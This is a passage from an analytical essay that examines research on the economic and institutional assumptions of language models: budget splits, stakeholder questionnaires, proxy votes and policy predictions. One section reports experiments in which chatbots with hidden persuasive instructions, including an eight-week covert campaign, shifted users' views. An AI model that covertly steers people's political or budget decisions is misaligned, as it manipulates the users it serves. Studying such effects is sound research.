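Rescaling reduces the pension gap from a factor of about 2.8 to about 1.9, or 1.8 if disability spending counts as part of health. The gaps in health and family, which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also report as under-funded, almost disappear. Employment and housing, which were already over-funded, rise to about three and six times the reference. Rescaling assumes that money for schools comes out of every other area in proportion, but a model might take it mainly from pensions. Still, a large part of the reported pension gap comes from comparing two different kinds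 of budget.

The number of sub-categories also matters. Pensions have five, health has eleven, and housing and employment have seven each. The models' averages for housing and employment are within 1.5 points of an even spread across sub-categories, and so is GPT-4o's 7.9 percent for pensions. Similarly, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 2001 that American savers tended to divide their pension contributions evenly among the funds their plan offered. An even spread can't explain Claude's budgets, which gave pensions almost four times an even share. For GPT-4o, though, it is a simpler explanation than public debate, and splitting pensions into ten items and merging housing into two would be an easy way to test it.

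### Did the models adapt to the country?

GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 percent in Spain and 8.0 percent in Germany, and its other shares barely differed either. DeepSeek gave pensions an average of 16.4 percent in Spain and 13.7 percent in Germany, but its six runs for Spain alone ranged from 12 to 20 percent. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán found that only Claude adapted its budget appreciably, giving pensions 25.6 percent in Spain and 19.7 percent in Germany, and health 22.4 percent in Spain and 25.7 percent in Germany. They add that no model reproduced the real differences between the two welfare states.

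That judgement is slightly unfair to Claude, because a single reference for both countries cannot show how they differ. In 2023, old-age and survivors' benefits made up 50.7 percent of spending on social benefits in Spain and 41.6 percent in Germany, according to Eustat's *Expenditure on social benefits by functions and country* (2025), a table from the Basque statistics office. Sickness and health care made up 28.6 percent in Spain and 33.3 percent in Germany. Claude's shares for both areas differed between the countries in the right direction and by roughly the right proportion, although it wrongly put health ahead of pensions in Germany.

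Claude's allocation may reflect knowledge of the two countries or only the wording of the prompt. Only the Spanish description mentioned an underfunded long-term care system. Swapping the two descriptions while keeping the country names would separate these explanations. Grok's pension share also seems to have differed by country. The published averages imply about 11 percent for Spain and 15 percent for Germany, the opposite of the real difference.

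### Test statistics too large for six runs

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán checked whether the models really differed with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the values together and measures how far apart the models' average ranks are. Four models with six runs each give 24 values. Even if no two models' values overlapped, the test statistic, H, would be 21.6, or at most 23 after a correction for ties. The reported H for justice in Spain is 49.54, which is above that maximum.

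The paper compares models two at a time using the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic, U, counts how often a value from one model exceeds a value from the other. Six runs per model give 36 pairs of values, so U cannot exceed 36. But for pensions in Spain, the paper reports U values of 555 for Claude against GPT-4o and 628 for Claude against DeepSeek.

The analysis probably counted each sub-category in each run as a separate observation. Pensions have five sub-categories, so each model would contribute 30 values and U could reach 900. With 30 values per model, a U of 628 gives a p-value of about 0.008, which matches the reported one. That p-value is not corrected for testing six pairs of models, although the paper describes such a correction.

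Sub-categories from the same run are not independent, because a model fills them in together and they share a fixed total. Treating them as independent inflates the sample size, but it also mixes large items with small ones, which can hide a real difference. The main result for pensions still holds. Claude's six Spanish runs lie between 24 and 26 percent, above every run of GPT-4o or DeepSeek, so the correct U is 36 for both pairs, with an exact p-value of 0.002, or 0.013 after correction for six pairs. The published figures don't allow the same check for most other areas. All six runs used the same wording, so they measure random variation in a model's output, not how much the budget depends on the question's wording.

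### Is the pattern liberal?

The models' average budgets give more to health than to pensions, as the American and British budgets do. A small public pension share might suggest a liberal market economy, since the OECD notes that pensions are the largest item of public social spending in most member countries, while health is the largest in the English-speaking ones. But splitting the money evenly across the list's sub-categories would also put health ahead of pensions, because health has more than twice as many of them.

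OECD figures for 2021 allow a broader comparison. *Public social expenditure by policy area* (2026), a table from Japan's labour policy institute (JILPT), reproduces them. Here the five shared areas again add up to 100, and pensions include survivors' benefits.

| Area | Models, for Spain | US | UK | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 25.6 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Health | 31.2 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 37.3 | 30.8 |
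| Family | 9.9 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Employment | 18.8 | 11.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Housing | 14.6 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The models' budget does not closely match any of the four national budgets. About 27 percent of the money would have to move to match the American or British budget, compared with 24 percent for the German and 25 percent for the Swedish. These differences are too small to call the pattern coordinated, but they don't support calling it liberal either. The British employment figure is too low because Britain published no data on active labour market programmes, such as training and job placement. The American employment figure includes pandemic spending.

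The pandemic matters less for Germany and Sweden. JILPT's *Public social expenditure by policy area* (2025), the previous edition, has their figures for 2019. Pensions took 40.6 percent of German public social spending that year and 40.2 percent in 2021. The Swedish share rose from 37.2 to 39.2 percent.

Public budgets also omit much of what is distinctive about a liberal welfare state. According to the OECD's *Social spending*, private social spending, mainly on health insurance and pensions, was 12.8 percent of GDP in the United States in 2021, while the OECD average was about 3.5 percent. An adviser might cut Spain's public pensions to adopt the American model, in which workers save through their employers, or merely because the housing crisis was a distraction. The models' written reasons might show which explanation fits them better, but Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán counted frequent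 words in them and did not look for private provision.

### Why contributory pensions mark the German type

The share of benefit spending that goes to pensions is a weak marker of the German model. In Eustat's figures, old-age and survivors' benefits take 41.6 percent of benefit spending in Germany and 39.4 percent in Denmark, but the two countries fund social protection very differently. Eustat's *Social Protection income indicators by country* (2025) shows that employers and insured people contributed 64.5 percent of the funding in Germany in 2023 but only 19.7 percent in Denmark, where general government paid most of the rest. In Sweden, they contributed 46.9 percent.

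In Germany, employers and employees pay equal contributions on wages into the statutory pension scheme. An employee gets one pension point for a year at average earnings and half a point for a year at half the average, and the number of points largely determines the pension. Representatives of employers and insured people sit on the scheme's governing bodies.

This design puts Germany in Esping-Andersen's conservative group. It adds to the incentive to learn a specialised trade, because a long career in a well-paid skilled job leads to a good pension. Contributors also tend to see the pension as something they have earned, which makes it hard for a government to cut. American Social Security is also based on payroll contributions, but its formula favours low earners, so skilled workers rely more on private saving for their retirement income.

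The budget task reveals none of this because it covers only how much to spend, not who pays or what entitles a person to a benefit. In Germany, pension contributions go to the pension scheme, and a minister cannot move them to housing. But the prompt presents the whole $1.20 trillion as one sum to divide, as if contributions were general taxes, so a model that moved pension money elsewhere was partly following instructions.

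Spain is a poor choice to compare with Germany in a test of liberal and coordinated economies. Hall and Soskice classed it as ambiguous. Its welfare state, like Germany's, is contributory, and contributions supply 54.4 percent of its funding. The OECD groups Spain with countries where most benefits depend on past earnings and less than 15 percent of cash benefits reach the poorest fifth of working-age people. Ireland would make a sharper contrast because it is a liberal economy that devotes only 32.8 percent of its benefit spending to old age and survivors and 42.4 percent to sickness and health care.

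### Whether a model's budget changes people's own

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán worry that officials who consult models on budgets would adopt the models' priorities. They base this worry on a GPT-3.5-era experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. In the experiment, 299 American Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing leftover city funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget, discussed it with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and then submitted a final budget.

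Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. About 54 percent of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, though the sample for that question was small. The researchers measured budgets only right after the conversation.

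The experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to persuade can change how a budget is divided. A default differs because the model has no instruction to argue for it. Later experiments have varied the design more than they have repeated it, and their results are mixed even for chatbots instructed to persuade.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that argued for more, argued for less or stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for more raised people's preferred spending by 0.43 points on an eight-point scale. The one arguing for less had no significant effect, and views on other kinds of spending, such as schools, didn't change significantly. Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect among people whose values clashed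 with the chatbot's. This is doubtful, because 11.3 percent of liberals lowered their preference after talking to the chatbot that argued for more spending, compared with 13.2 percent after talking to the neutral one.

Warnings may help more than Fisher and colleagues' result suggests. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling Americans that a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive on economic policy. Slow, covert persuasion seems to have little effect. In a field experiment on universal basic income, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views for eight weeks without telling them it was doing so. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

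Two experiments come closer to showing models' default behaviour because their chatbots were not instructed to persuade. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), British participants decided how they would split a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it. Those who consulted ChatGPT-5.5 gave the charity £25.80 on average and those without advice gave £30.40, a difference that was not statistically significant.

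Maier and colleagues also put the decision to the model directly, 20 times as a participant and 20 times as an adviser, and it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. When it suggested an amount in live conversations, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. The Spanish budget a model produces in a single call could differ just as much from the one it would recommend after an hour's discussion with a Spanish official.

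## Whether models put shareholders or other stakeholders first

The interests of shareholders, employees and customers sometimes conflict, and managers have to decide between them. Liberal and coordinated market economies handle these conflicts through different institutions, so whose interests a language model puts first looks like a good clue to which kind of economy it treats as the default.

Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*. They took a business-ethics questionnaire that psychologists normally give to people and gave it to five models 100 times each. The models rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) and had to answer without giving reasons. The table shows the average ratings for the three statements the researchers analysed.

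| Model | Responsibility and profit can be compatible | Ethics is the most important thing a firm can do | "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.86 | 6.82 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 8.02 | 7.33 | 2.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.12 | 7.03 | 2.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.00 | 8.69 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.83 | 9.00 | 7.43 |

Ontrup and colleagues suggest that Claude may have a bias towards stakeholder capitalism, while Llama and DeepSeek take a more traditional view centred on shareholders. But in all 100 runs, Llama also strongly agreed that ethics is the most important thing a firm can do, which contradicts the statement that nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy. Across the five models, agreement with the two statements has a rank correlation of 0.9, whereas a real difference in outlook should make it negative.

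A habit of agreeing, which survey researchers call acquiescence, could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because Llama and DeepSeek agreed less strongly than the other three models in a second questionnaire, on environmental cooperation with suppliers and customers. Adding a reversed statement, such as "A firm can be well run even if its stockholders are unhappy", would show how much of the result comes from acquiescence.

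The stockholder statement is one of three meant to measure the same attitude. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer related statements consistently, was only 0.25 for this group, which implies an average correlation of about 0.1 between the statements. In the original study with human respondents, alpha was 0.64, which implies an average correlation of about 0.37. Ontrup and colleagues therefore analysed single statements instead of combined scores. They say they chose the statement most closely tied to each group's common factor, but they could not estimate those ties for the stockholder group, so it is unclear why this statement should represent it.

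Ontrup and colleagues also told the models that they worked for a company with one of four cultures: family-like, entrepreneurial, competitive or rule-bound. The ratings varied widely with the assigned culture, so role prompts might also be a way to correct a default. On all three statements, the test statistic for the assigned culture was at least seven times as large as that for the choice of model. Oddly, the models agreed most that ethics comes first when they played employees of the competitive company. Because the ratings depend so much on a paragraph about the employer, they are weak evidence of what a model assumes without one.

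### Three ideas in one statement

Even with perfect reliability, the stockholder statement would be a poor test of institutional defaults, because it runs together three ideas about corporate governance.

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company in its shareholders' interests, while employees rely on their contracts and labour law for protection. Few defenders of this view would accept that "nothing else matters". Milton Friedman, its best-known advocate, could have disagreed with the statement because he wrote in 1970 that managers should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

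In voluntary stakeholder management, managers choose to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. This idea is common in American business writing. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them committed themselves to all of these groups without giving employees a vote on anything.

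Codetermination gives employees rights that don't depend on managers' goodwill. German managers have to negotiate with the works council whether or not they care about the staff, while American managers can decide alone. One would therefore expect a low rating like Claude's from a model trained on American management books, and such a model might never mention a works council. None of the questionnaire's 13 statements concerns works councils or employees' seats on boards.

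Company law in liberal economies can also favour stakeholders without giving employees a share in decisions. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places directors' duties in common-law countries on a scale from shareholder primacy to "stakeholder value". British directors must have regard to employees' interests while promoting the company's success for its shareholders, but employees have very little ability to enforce such duties. A model that describes the British rule accurately departs from strict shareholder primacy but is still describing a liberal market economy.

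### Models as investors and managers

Models show a clearer preference on questionnaires for investors than on the business-ethics one. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) gave ten models a survey of fund managers, again 100 times each. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance. One question was how much long-term return the respondent would let a company sacrifice to improve its environmental and social performance. A third of the human fund managers would accept no sacrifice, but no model chose that answer. The preference doesn't seem to come from the role of fund manager, because it became stronger when Li and Yu removed that role from the prompts for the ChatGPT models.

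Li and Yu's result is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek V3's agreement that nothing matters except the stockholders' happiness, since one of their ten models came from DeepSeek. Their result is probably the better guide because it holds across ten models and several questions. But it concerns only the second idea. An investor who gives up a little return for cleaner factories or better working conditions makes a voluntary choice and can reverse it next year.

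Votes on shareholder proposals come closer to real decisions. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B act as a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. The model read 5,185 shareholder proposals to American companies from 2009 to 2021, along with each sponsor's argument and management's reply. It recommended voting for 87 percent of them, while Qwen3-Next-80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, supported only 8 percent. ISS, the largest proxy adviser, had supported 74 percent.

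Voting for a proposal does not necessarily show support for shareholder primacy, so the votes don't establish that Llama sides with shareholders and Qwen with managers, even though managers opposed nearly all the proposals. Lee and Souther matched 4,566 of the proposals to an ISS guideline, and a third of those were about environmental or social matters, such as human rights and political lobbying. Many others would give shareholders more control over managers, such as the right to call special meetings.

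Llama's recommendations also depended little on the proposal. It supported 90 percent of those that ISS had supported and 79 percent of those that ISS had opposed. The same model agreed with all three statements in the ethics questionnaire, so a tendency to agree may explain both results. When Lee and Souther added the matching guideline to the prompt, Llama's support was 82 percent and Qwen's was 66 percent. The gap between the models shrank from 79 percentage points to 15, which suggests that most of the original gap did not reflect stable positions on corporate governance.

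Research on AI voting also takes American institutions for granted. Lee and Souther's long list of proposal types has no category for employees' seats on the board. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose models that learn each investor's preferences and vote on the investor's behalf. Votes are in proportion to the money invested, so employees have a say only if they own shares.

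The closest experiment on management decisions is in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, by Foster and Rawski. They made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the manager of an imaginary firm and gave it 1,000 choices affecting shareholders, employees, consumers and society. In one example, the model picks one of four wages. At $7.07, shareholders gain $2,029 and employees $446. At $11.32, employees gain $2,507 and shareholders lose 31 cents. The wage doesn't change what consumers and society get, so the choice is almost entirely about how to divide money between shareholders and employees.

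Foster and Rawski assume that the model chooses as if it were maximising this function, apart from some random noise:

U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is one group's gain and each θ is the weight the model gives that group, with the weights adding up to 1. The parameter ρ captures aversion to inequality. If ρ is 1, the model adds up the weighted gains, and as ρ falls, the group with the smallest gain counts for more. Estimating ρ separately helps distinguish a model that chooses a middling wage because it values both groups equally from one that does so to avoid leaving anyone with very little.

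Foster and Rawski found that the model put employees and shareholders ahead of consumers and society. This may not be evidence against shareholder primacy, because the example prompt gives the firm's goal as to "balance the interests of different stakeholders". Given that goal, even a model with no leaning of its own might avoid the wage that is best for shareholders.

The set-up also gives the manager sole power over wages. In Germany, a sectoral agreement sets minimum pay at the firms it binds, and the works council has a say in how a firm structures any pay above that minimum. Foster and Rawski's experiment could therefore show a manager who is generous to employees, but not one who has to bargain with them.

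Models have also played chief executives and whole boards. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how well they reallocate resources in invented companies. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Wharton and INSEAD compared human and AI boards discussing the same business case. It also reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system as a voting director in October 2025. Both experiments are about the quality of decisions. No published experiment appears to have asked models for advice on layoffs or a plant closure and recorded whose rights the answers mentioned.

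### A plant closure under American and German law

Suppose a manager writes, "Our company has 900 employees and wants to close a factory where 200 people work. What do we have to do, and who has to agree?"

In the United States, nobody outside the company normally has to agree to the closure. Federal law requires 60 days' notice for a closure of this size, given to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. A company that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. If a union represents the workers, the company has to bargain over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay, but since a 1981 Supreme Court decision it generally does not have to bargain over a decision to close part of the business for purely economic reasons. Federal law requires no severance pay, though New Jersey makes large employers pay a week's wages for each year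 of service. A good answer for the United States would therefore cover notice, state law, any union contract and the legal releases that employees sign in return for severance.

An answer based on German law would first address whether the factory has a works council. If it does, the company has to inform the council while the closure is still a plan and negotiate two agreements with it. The first, the *Interessenausgleich* (reconciliation of interests), covers whether, when and how the factory will close. The second, the *Sozialplan* (social plan), compensates employees for their losses, usually through severance pay.

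The works council can't veto the closure. If the talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The board can impose a social plan but not a reconciliation of interests. However, a company that goes ahead without properly trying to negotiate one may owe the dismissed employees extra compensation, commonly up to a year's pay.

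Besides following the usual steps for mass dismissals, the company has to offer employees suitable vacancies at its other sites. The two sides often agree on a transfer company, which employs and retrains the workers for up to a year while they look for jobs. The union may call a strike for better severance terms. Employee representatives on the supervisory board can question the plan, but the shareholders' side can outvote them. Without a works council, the company has no duty to negotiate a social plan, and the procedure is much closer to the American one.

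Mentioning a social plan is a better sign than mentioning consultation that an answer assumes a coordinated economy, because Britain and Ireland require consultation too. Employees' representatives can obtain a social plan even if the company refuses to agree. Austria has a similar rule, but Sweden relies more on agreements between unions and employers, so an answer can fit a coordinated economy without mentioning a social plan.

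A model that strongly favours stakeholders might advise the manager to announce the closure early, pay generous severance and fund retraining. In Ohio, this advice would go well beyond what the law requires. In Germany, a manager who followed it could break the law by announcing a final decision before negotiating with the works council. A model that optimised only for profit could give better advice there, because the cost of a social plan and the delay from negotiations both affect profit.

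## How models judge regulation, redistribution and market outcomes

In most tests of their economic judgement, language models lean away from free-market views, though one might expect a model that treats American institutions as normal to hold them. The models tested tend to err towards the view that government intervention works, give more weight to unemployment and inequality than to growth, and agree with left-of-centre parties on political questionnaires. These results are weaker evidence against a liberal market default than they appear to be, mainly because the tests compare the market with the state and leave out coordination between unions and employers.

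### Predicting what a policy did

The most careful of these tests covers facts instead of opinions. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, started from 10,490 causal findings in leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, the model receives the treatment, the outcome and a paragraph about the setting, and must predict whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects.

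On most findings, people who favour government intervention and people who favour free markets would expect the same result. To find the exceptions, Lee and colleagues asked four models what each side would expect, without showing them the published result. They used the effect of a minimum wage on employment as the prompt's example of a disputed case. By majority vote, the models identified 1,056 findings on which the two sides would disagree. The published result matched the intervention side's expectation in 507 of these and the market side's in 371, for a total of 878.

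Twenty models then predicted the results. On average, they correctly predicted 70.3 percent of the findings that matched the intervention view and 59.8 percent of those that matched the market view, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. Seventeen of the twenty were more accurate on the intervention findings. To check whether the market findings were simply harder to predict, Lee and colleagues had another model rate each finding's difficulty, then compared 352 findings from each side, matched by subject and difficulty. The gap shrank only to 9.5 points. Rewording the prompt in five ways hardly changed the gap.

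The gap varied considerably by subject. It was 20.2 points for health care, 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, and lower for labour and financial regulation. For trade it was only 1.0 point, although that figure is based on at most 38 findings. A general preference for government intervention should have produced a larger gap for trade, since tariffs are a form of intervention. Perhaps the models learned economists' usual support for free trade along with their arguments for public health insurance.

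The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did better on market findings by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 12.8 points in the usual direction, so the exception doesn't extend to the whole Claude family. The most recent models in the sample tended to have the smallest gaps. Developers have released newer models since, so today's skew may be smaller than the sample average.

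### How much of the gap could be guessing

The gap could come from how models guess when unsure, rather than from ideology. Of the 878 published results, 57.7 percent matched the intervention view, so an unsure model will be right more often if it guesses that way. Suppose a model knows 30 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side's answer 57.7 percent of the time. It would correctly answer 30 + 70 × 0.577 = 70.4 percent of the intervention findings and 30 + 70 × 0.423 = 59.6 percent of the market findings. The twenty models actually averaged 70.3 and 59.8 percent.

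The 30 percent in this example was fitted to the models' overall accuracy, but given that figure, the gap follows from the base rate alone. Lee and colleagues also report that when the models chose one of the two disputed answers, they chose the intervention side's 59.5 percent of the time, close to its true share. Matching the findings by difficulty does not remove this effect, because it changes which findings are counted, not the models' guesses. The study's regression does not remove it either. After adjustment for model, subject, difficulty and the direction of the result, the odds of a correct answer were still about 50 percent higher for intervention findings.

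Guessing by the base rate cannot fully explain these gaps, because Qwen3-8B had a gap of 20.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of minus 3.3 on the same findings. The base rate may also be skewed, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, since journals do not publish a random sample of policy effects. A model that learned from those journals would then carry their skew into questions about policies nobody has studied.

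The ideological labels are another weak point, because language models assigned them. Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels; one accepted 93.6 percent and the other 98.4 percent. That is reassuring, but agreeing with a label already provided is easier than producing one independently. If the labelling models had a crude idea of what free-market economists expect, some findings labelled "market" would be surprising results that any well-read forecaster would predict wrongly.

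### Adding an example to the prompt

Lee and colleagues also tried to shift the models' answers by adding to the prompt one solved example from a paper on a similar subject. The example's result matched the intervention view, matched the market view or was undisputed. If the skew were shallow, a market example should have improved accuracy on market findings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the twenty models.

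| Example in the prompt | Intervention findings | Market findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Undisputed | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| Matches intervention view | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Matches market view | 60.7 | 63.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a single example does not reliably correct the skew. On market findings, a market example did hardly better than an intervention example overall, but the effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 did 11.2 points better with the intervention example, while Qwen3-14B did 18.3 points better with the market example. Each comparison uses about 130 cases on each side, so a difference of up to about 12 points could be noise.

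The averages complicate this conclusion. The gap almost vanishes when the models are given any example, even an undisputed one, mainly because they get worse at the intervention findings. An example with no ideological content cannot have corrected an ideological bias. More likely, the example distracted the models, or the findings for which a similar paper was available differ from the rest. The published figures cannot separate these explanations, because the row without an example covers all 878 findings, while the other rows cover only those with a suitable match. Either way, a correction would have to make the models more accurate about markets, and the examples did not improve that accuracy much.

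### Intervention is not coordination

Even if models were shown to favour intervention, that would not mean they favour coordinated market economies. The prompt that produced the labels defines one side by its support for markets, deregulation and flexible labour markets, and the other by its support for regulation, redistribution, labour protection and social insurance. Neither definition includes anything like an employer association, yet in Germany associations of employers and workers do much of what the state does elsewhere.

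The difference is clearest in pay. A statutory minimum wage and a sectoral agreement can both stop a hotel from paying its cleaners less than a certain amount, but the state sets that amount in the first case, and unions and employers negotiate it in the second.

| How cleaners' pay is set | State intervention | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Each hotel decides | No | No |
| Parliament sets a minimum wage | Yes | No |
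| Unions and employers agree on industry rates | No | Yes |
| The government extends such an agreement to every hotel | Yes | Yes |

A minimum wage is usually a single rate for the whole labour market, while a sectoral agreement sets different rates for different grades of work. Employers and unions can also trade pay against working hours, holidays or apprentices' wages. A sectoral agreement can therefore support the training system in a way that a single minimum rate cannot. A free-market economist and a Swedish union official might both oppose a statutory minimum wage, but for opposite reasons.

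Countries also combine the two. Germany has a minimum wage, but increases are normally proposed by a commission in which unions and employers have equal votes. In Australia, a liberal market economy, a public tribunal sets minimum rates for each industry. The result resembles a sectoral agreement, although the state decides. Labelling any of these arrangements simply as "intervention" hides how wages are set, which matters for distinguishing liberal from coordinated economies.

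Health care, where the gap was largest, has the same problem. Most Germans belong to a statutory health insurance fund, and most funds are governed jointly by representatives of members and employers. A model's prediction that compulsory insurance will improve people's health may reflect such funds, Britain's National Health Service or American Medicaid, all of which count as intervention.

### The same wage floor in two labour markets

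Inferring ideology from a model's predictions about cause and effect is also difficult because the same policy can have different effects under different institutions. A mistaken assumption about the country can therefore look like political bias.

Suppose an American town and a German town each introduce a minimum wage of 14 an hour in their own currency. In the American town, many small hotels compete for cleaners and each sets its own pay. At the weakest hotels a cleaner brings in only 13 an hour, so some of them cut jobs when the minimum takes effect. In the German town, every cleaner already earns 14.50 under a sectoral agreement, so the minimum changes nobody's wage and employment stays the same.

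For the American town, the correct answer is that employment falls, as the market view predicts. A model that wrongly assumes a sectoral agreement will answer that there is no effect, and a researcher will record an error towards intervention. For the German town, the correct answer is that there is no effect. A model that assumes American institutions will predict job losses, and the researcher will record an error towards the market. The two models may apply the same economic theory and differ only in the institutions they assume.

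A model that assumes American institutions won't necessarily err in favor of the market. Suppose instead that one large hotel dominates the American town. It employs 80 cleaners at 11 an hour, and each brings in 15. To attract one more, it would have to offer 11.05 and pay the other 80 the extra five cents too. The 81st cleaner would therefore cost 11.05 + 80 × 0.05 = 15.05 an hour, slightly more than the 15 they would bring in, so the hotel stops at 80. With a wage floor of 14, the hotel has to pay everyone 14 anyway, so an extra cleaner costs only 14 and still brings in 15. The hotel then keeps hiring as long as it can find people at that wage.

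Economists call this monopsony, meaning that a buyer, here an employer, is large enough to influence the price. In this version the American answer is "employment rises", which fits the intervention view, while the German answer is still "no effect". An American default could therefore produce errors in either direction, depending on which kind of local labour market the model assumes.

Lee and colleagues gave models a paragraph about each study's setting, which should prevent the crudest mistakes of this kind because it usually gives some idea of where and when the study took place. The models may still ignore that information. Lee and colleagues report results by subject but not by country, so we can't yet tell whether the models did worse on German findings than on American ones.

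### Approval when the forecasts are given

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) avoids the problem of the two towns by telling the model what the policy will do. It uses a conjoint experiment, a survey method that varies several features of a proposal at once and measures how much each one affects the response. The model plays a minister or central bank governor in "Country X" and scores a proposal from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The proposal is a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. It comes with staff economists' forecasts for seven outcomes, each in a higher or a lower version.

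Seven outcomes with two versions each make 128 combinations, and five policies make 640 different prompts. Chupilkin ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-4o mini and then fitted this equation to the 64,000 scores:

Score = α + β₁·Growth + β₂·Inequality + β₃·Pollution + β₄·Debt + β₅·Inflation + β₆·Unemployment + β₇·Bank risk + error

Each variable equals 1 if the prompt contains the higher forecast and 0 if it contains the lower one. Because every combination occurs equally often, each coefficient β is the average score with the higher forecast minus the average score with the lower one. For example, proposals with low unemployment scored 69 on average and those with high unemployment scored 53, so the coefficient is about −16.

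| Outcome | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower rate | Higher rate | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall | They rise | −14.5 |
| Income inequality | Gini falls 2 points | Gini rises 2 points | −14.3 |
| Bank stress | System stays stable | Risk increases | −12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
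| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 0.5 points above baseline | 2 points above baseline | +2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model gives the most weight to unemployment, inequality, the environment and financial stability, and the least to growth, an outlook that some would call left of centre. But each outcome's coefficient depends on how far apart its two forecasts are, and these gaps are not equivalent across outcomes. The forecasts for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, differ by four points. That is a very large difference for a two-year forecast, since the Gini usually moves by well under a point a year in a rich country. The growth forecasts differ by only 1.5 points. The model's coefficients are 14.3 for inequality and 2.9 for growth, but its score changes by 3.6 per point of inequality and 2.0 per point of growth, a much smaller contrast.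 Even this comparison means little, because a point of Gini and a point of growth have no common unit.

A second defect is that both growth forecasts are good news, with growth rising above the baseline, whereas high inflation or bank stress is plainly bad. A minister who valued growth highly might still see less difference between a good forecast and a very good one than between a safe banking system and a shaky one. Adding a recession forecast would probably have produced a larger coefficient.

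The ranking is more informative when the same forecasts appear under different policies. GPT-4o mini gave inflation more than twice as much weight as a central bank governor than as a trade minister, so it did respond to its role. It still marked the interest-rate decision down slightly more for higher inequality (14.0 points) than for higher inflation (12.9). Few central banks have any mandate to reduce inequality, so this ordering would be hard to defend as professional judgement, although the two changes were of unequal size, which makes this comparison less clear too.

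Chupilkin repeated the stimulus part with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude 3.5 models. All four reacted most to unemployment, with effects ranging from 12 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones.

If the weights are real, they fit the record of the coordinated economies in Hall and Soskice's figures, which combined lower unemployment and more equal incomes with slower growth. But the model could favour those results without favouring those countries' institutions. All five proposals come from a government or a central bank, and none gives unions or employer associations a role in decisions. The regulatory reform "revises labour, product-market, and environmental rules" without saying whether it tightens or loosens them, so the model could approve of it without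 favouring regulation.

### German voting-advice questions

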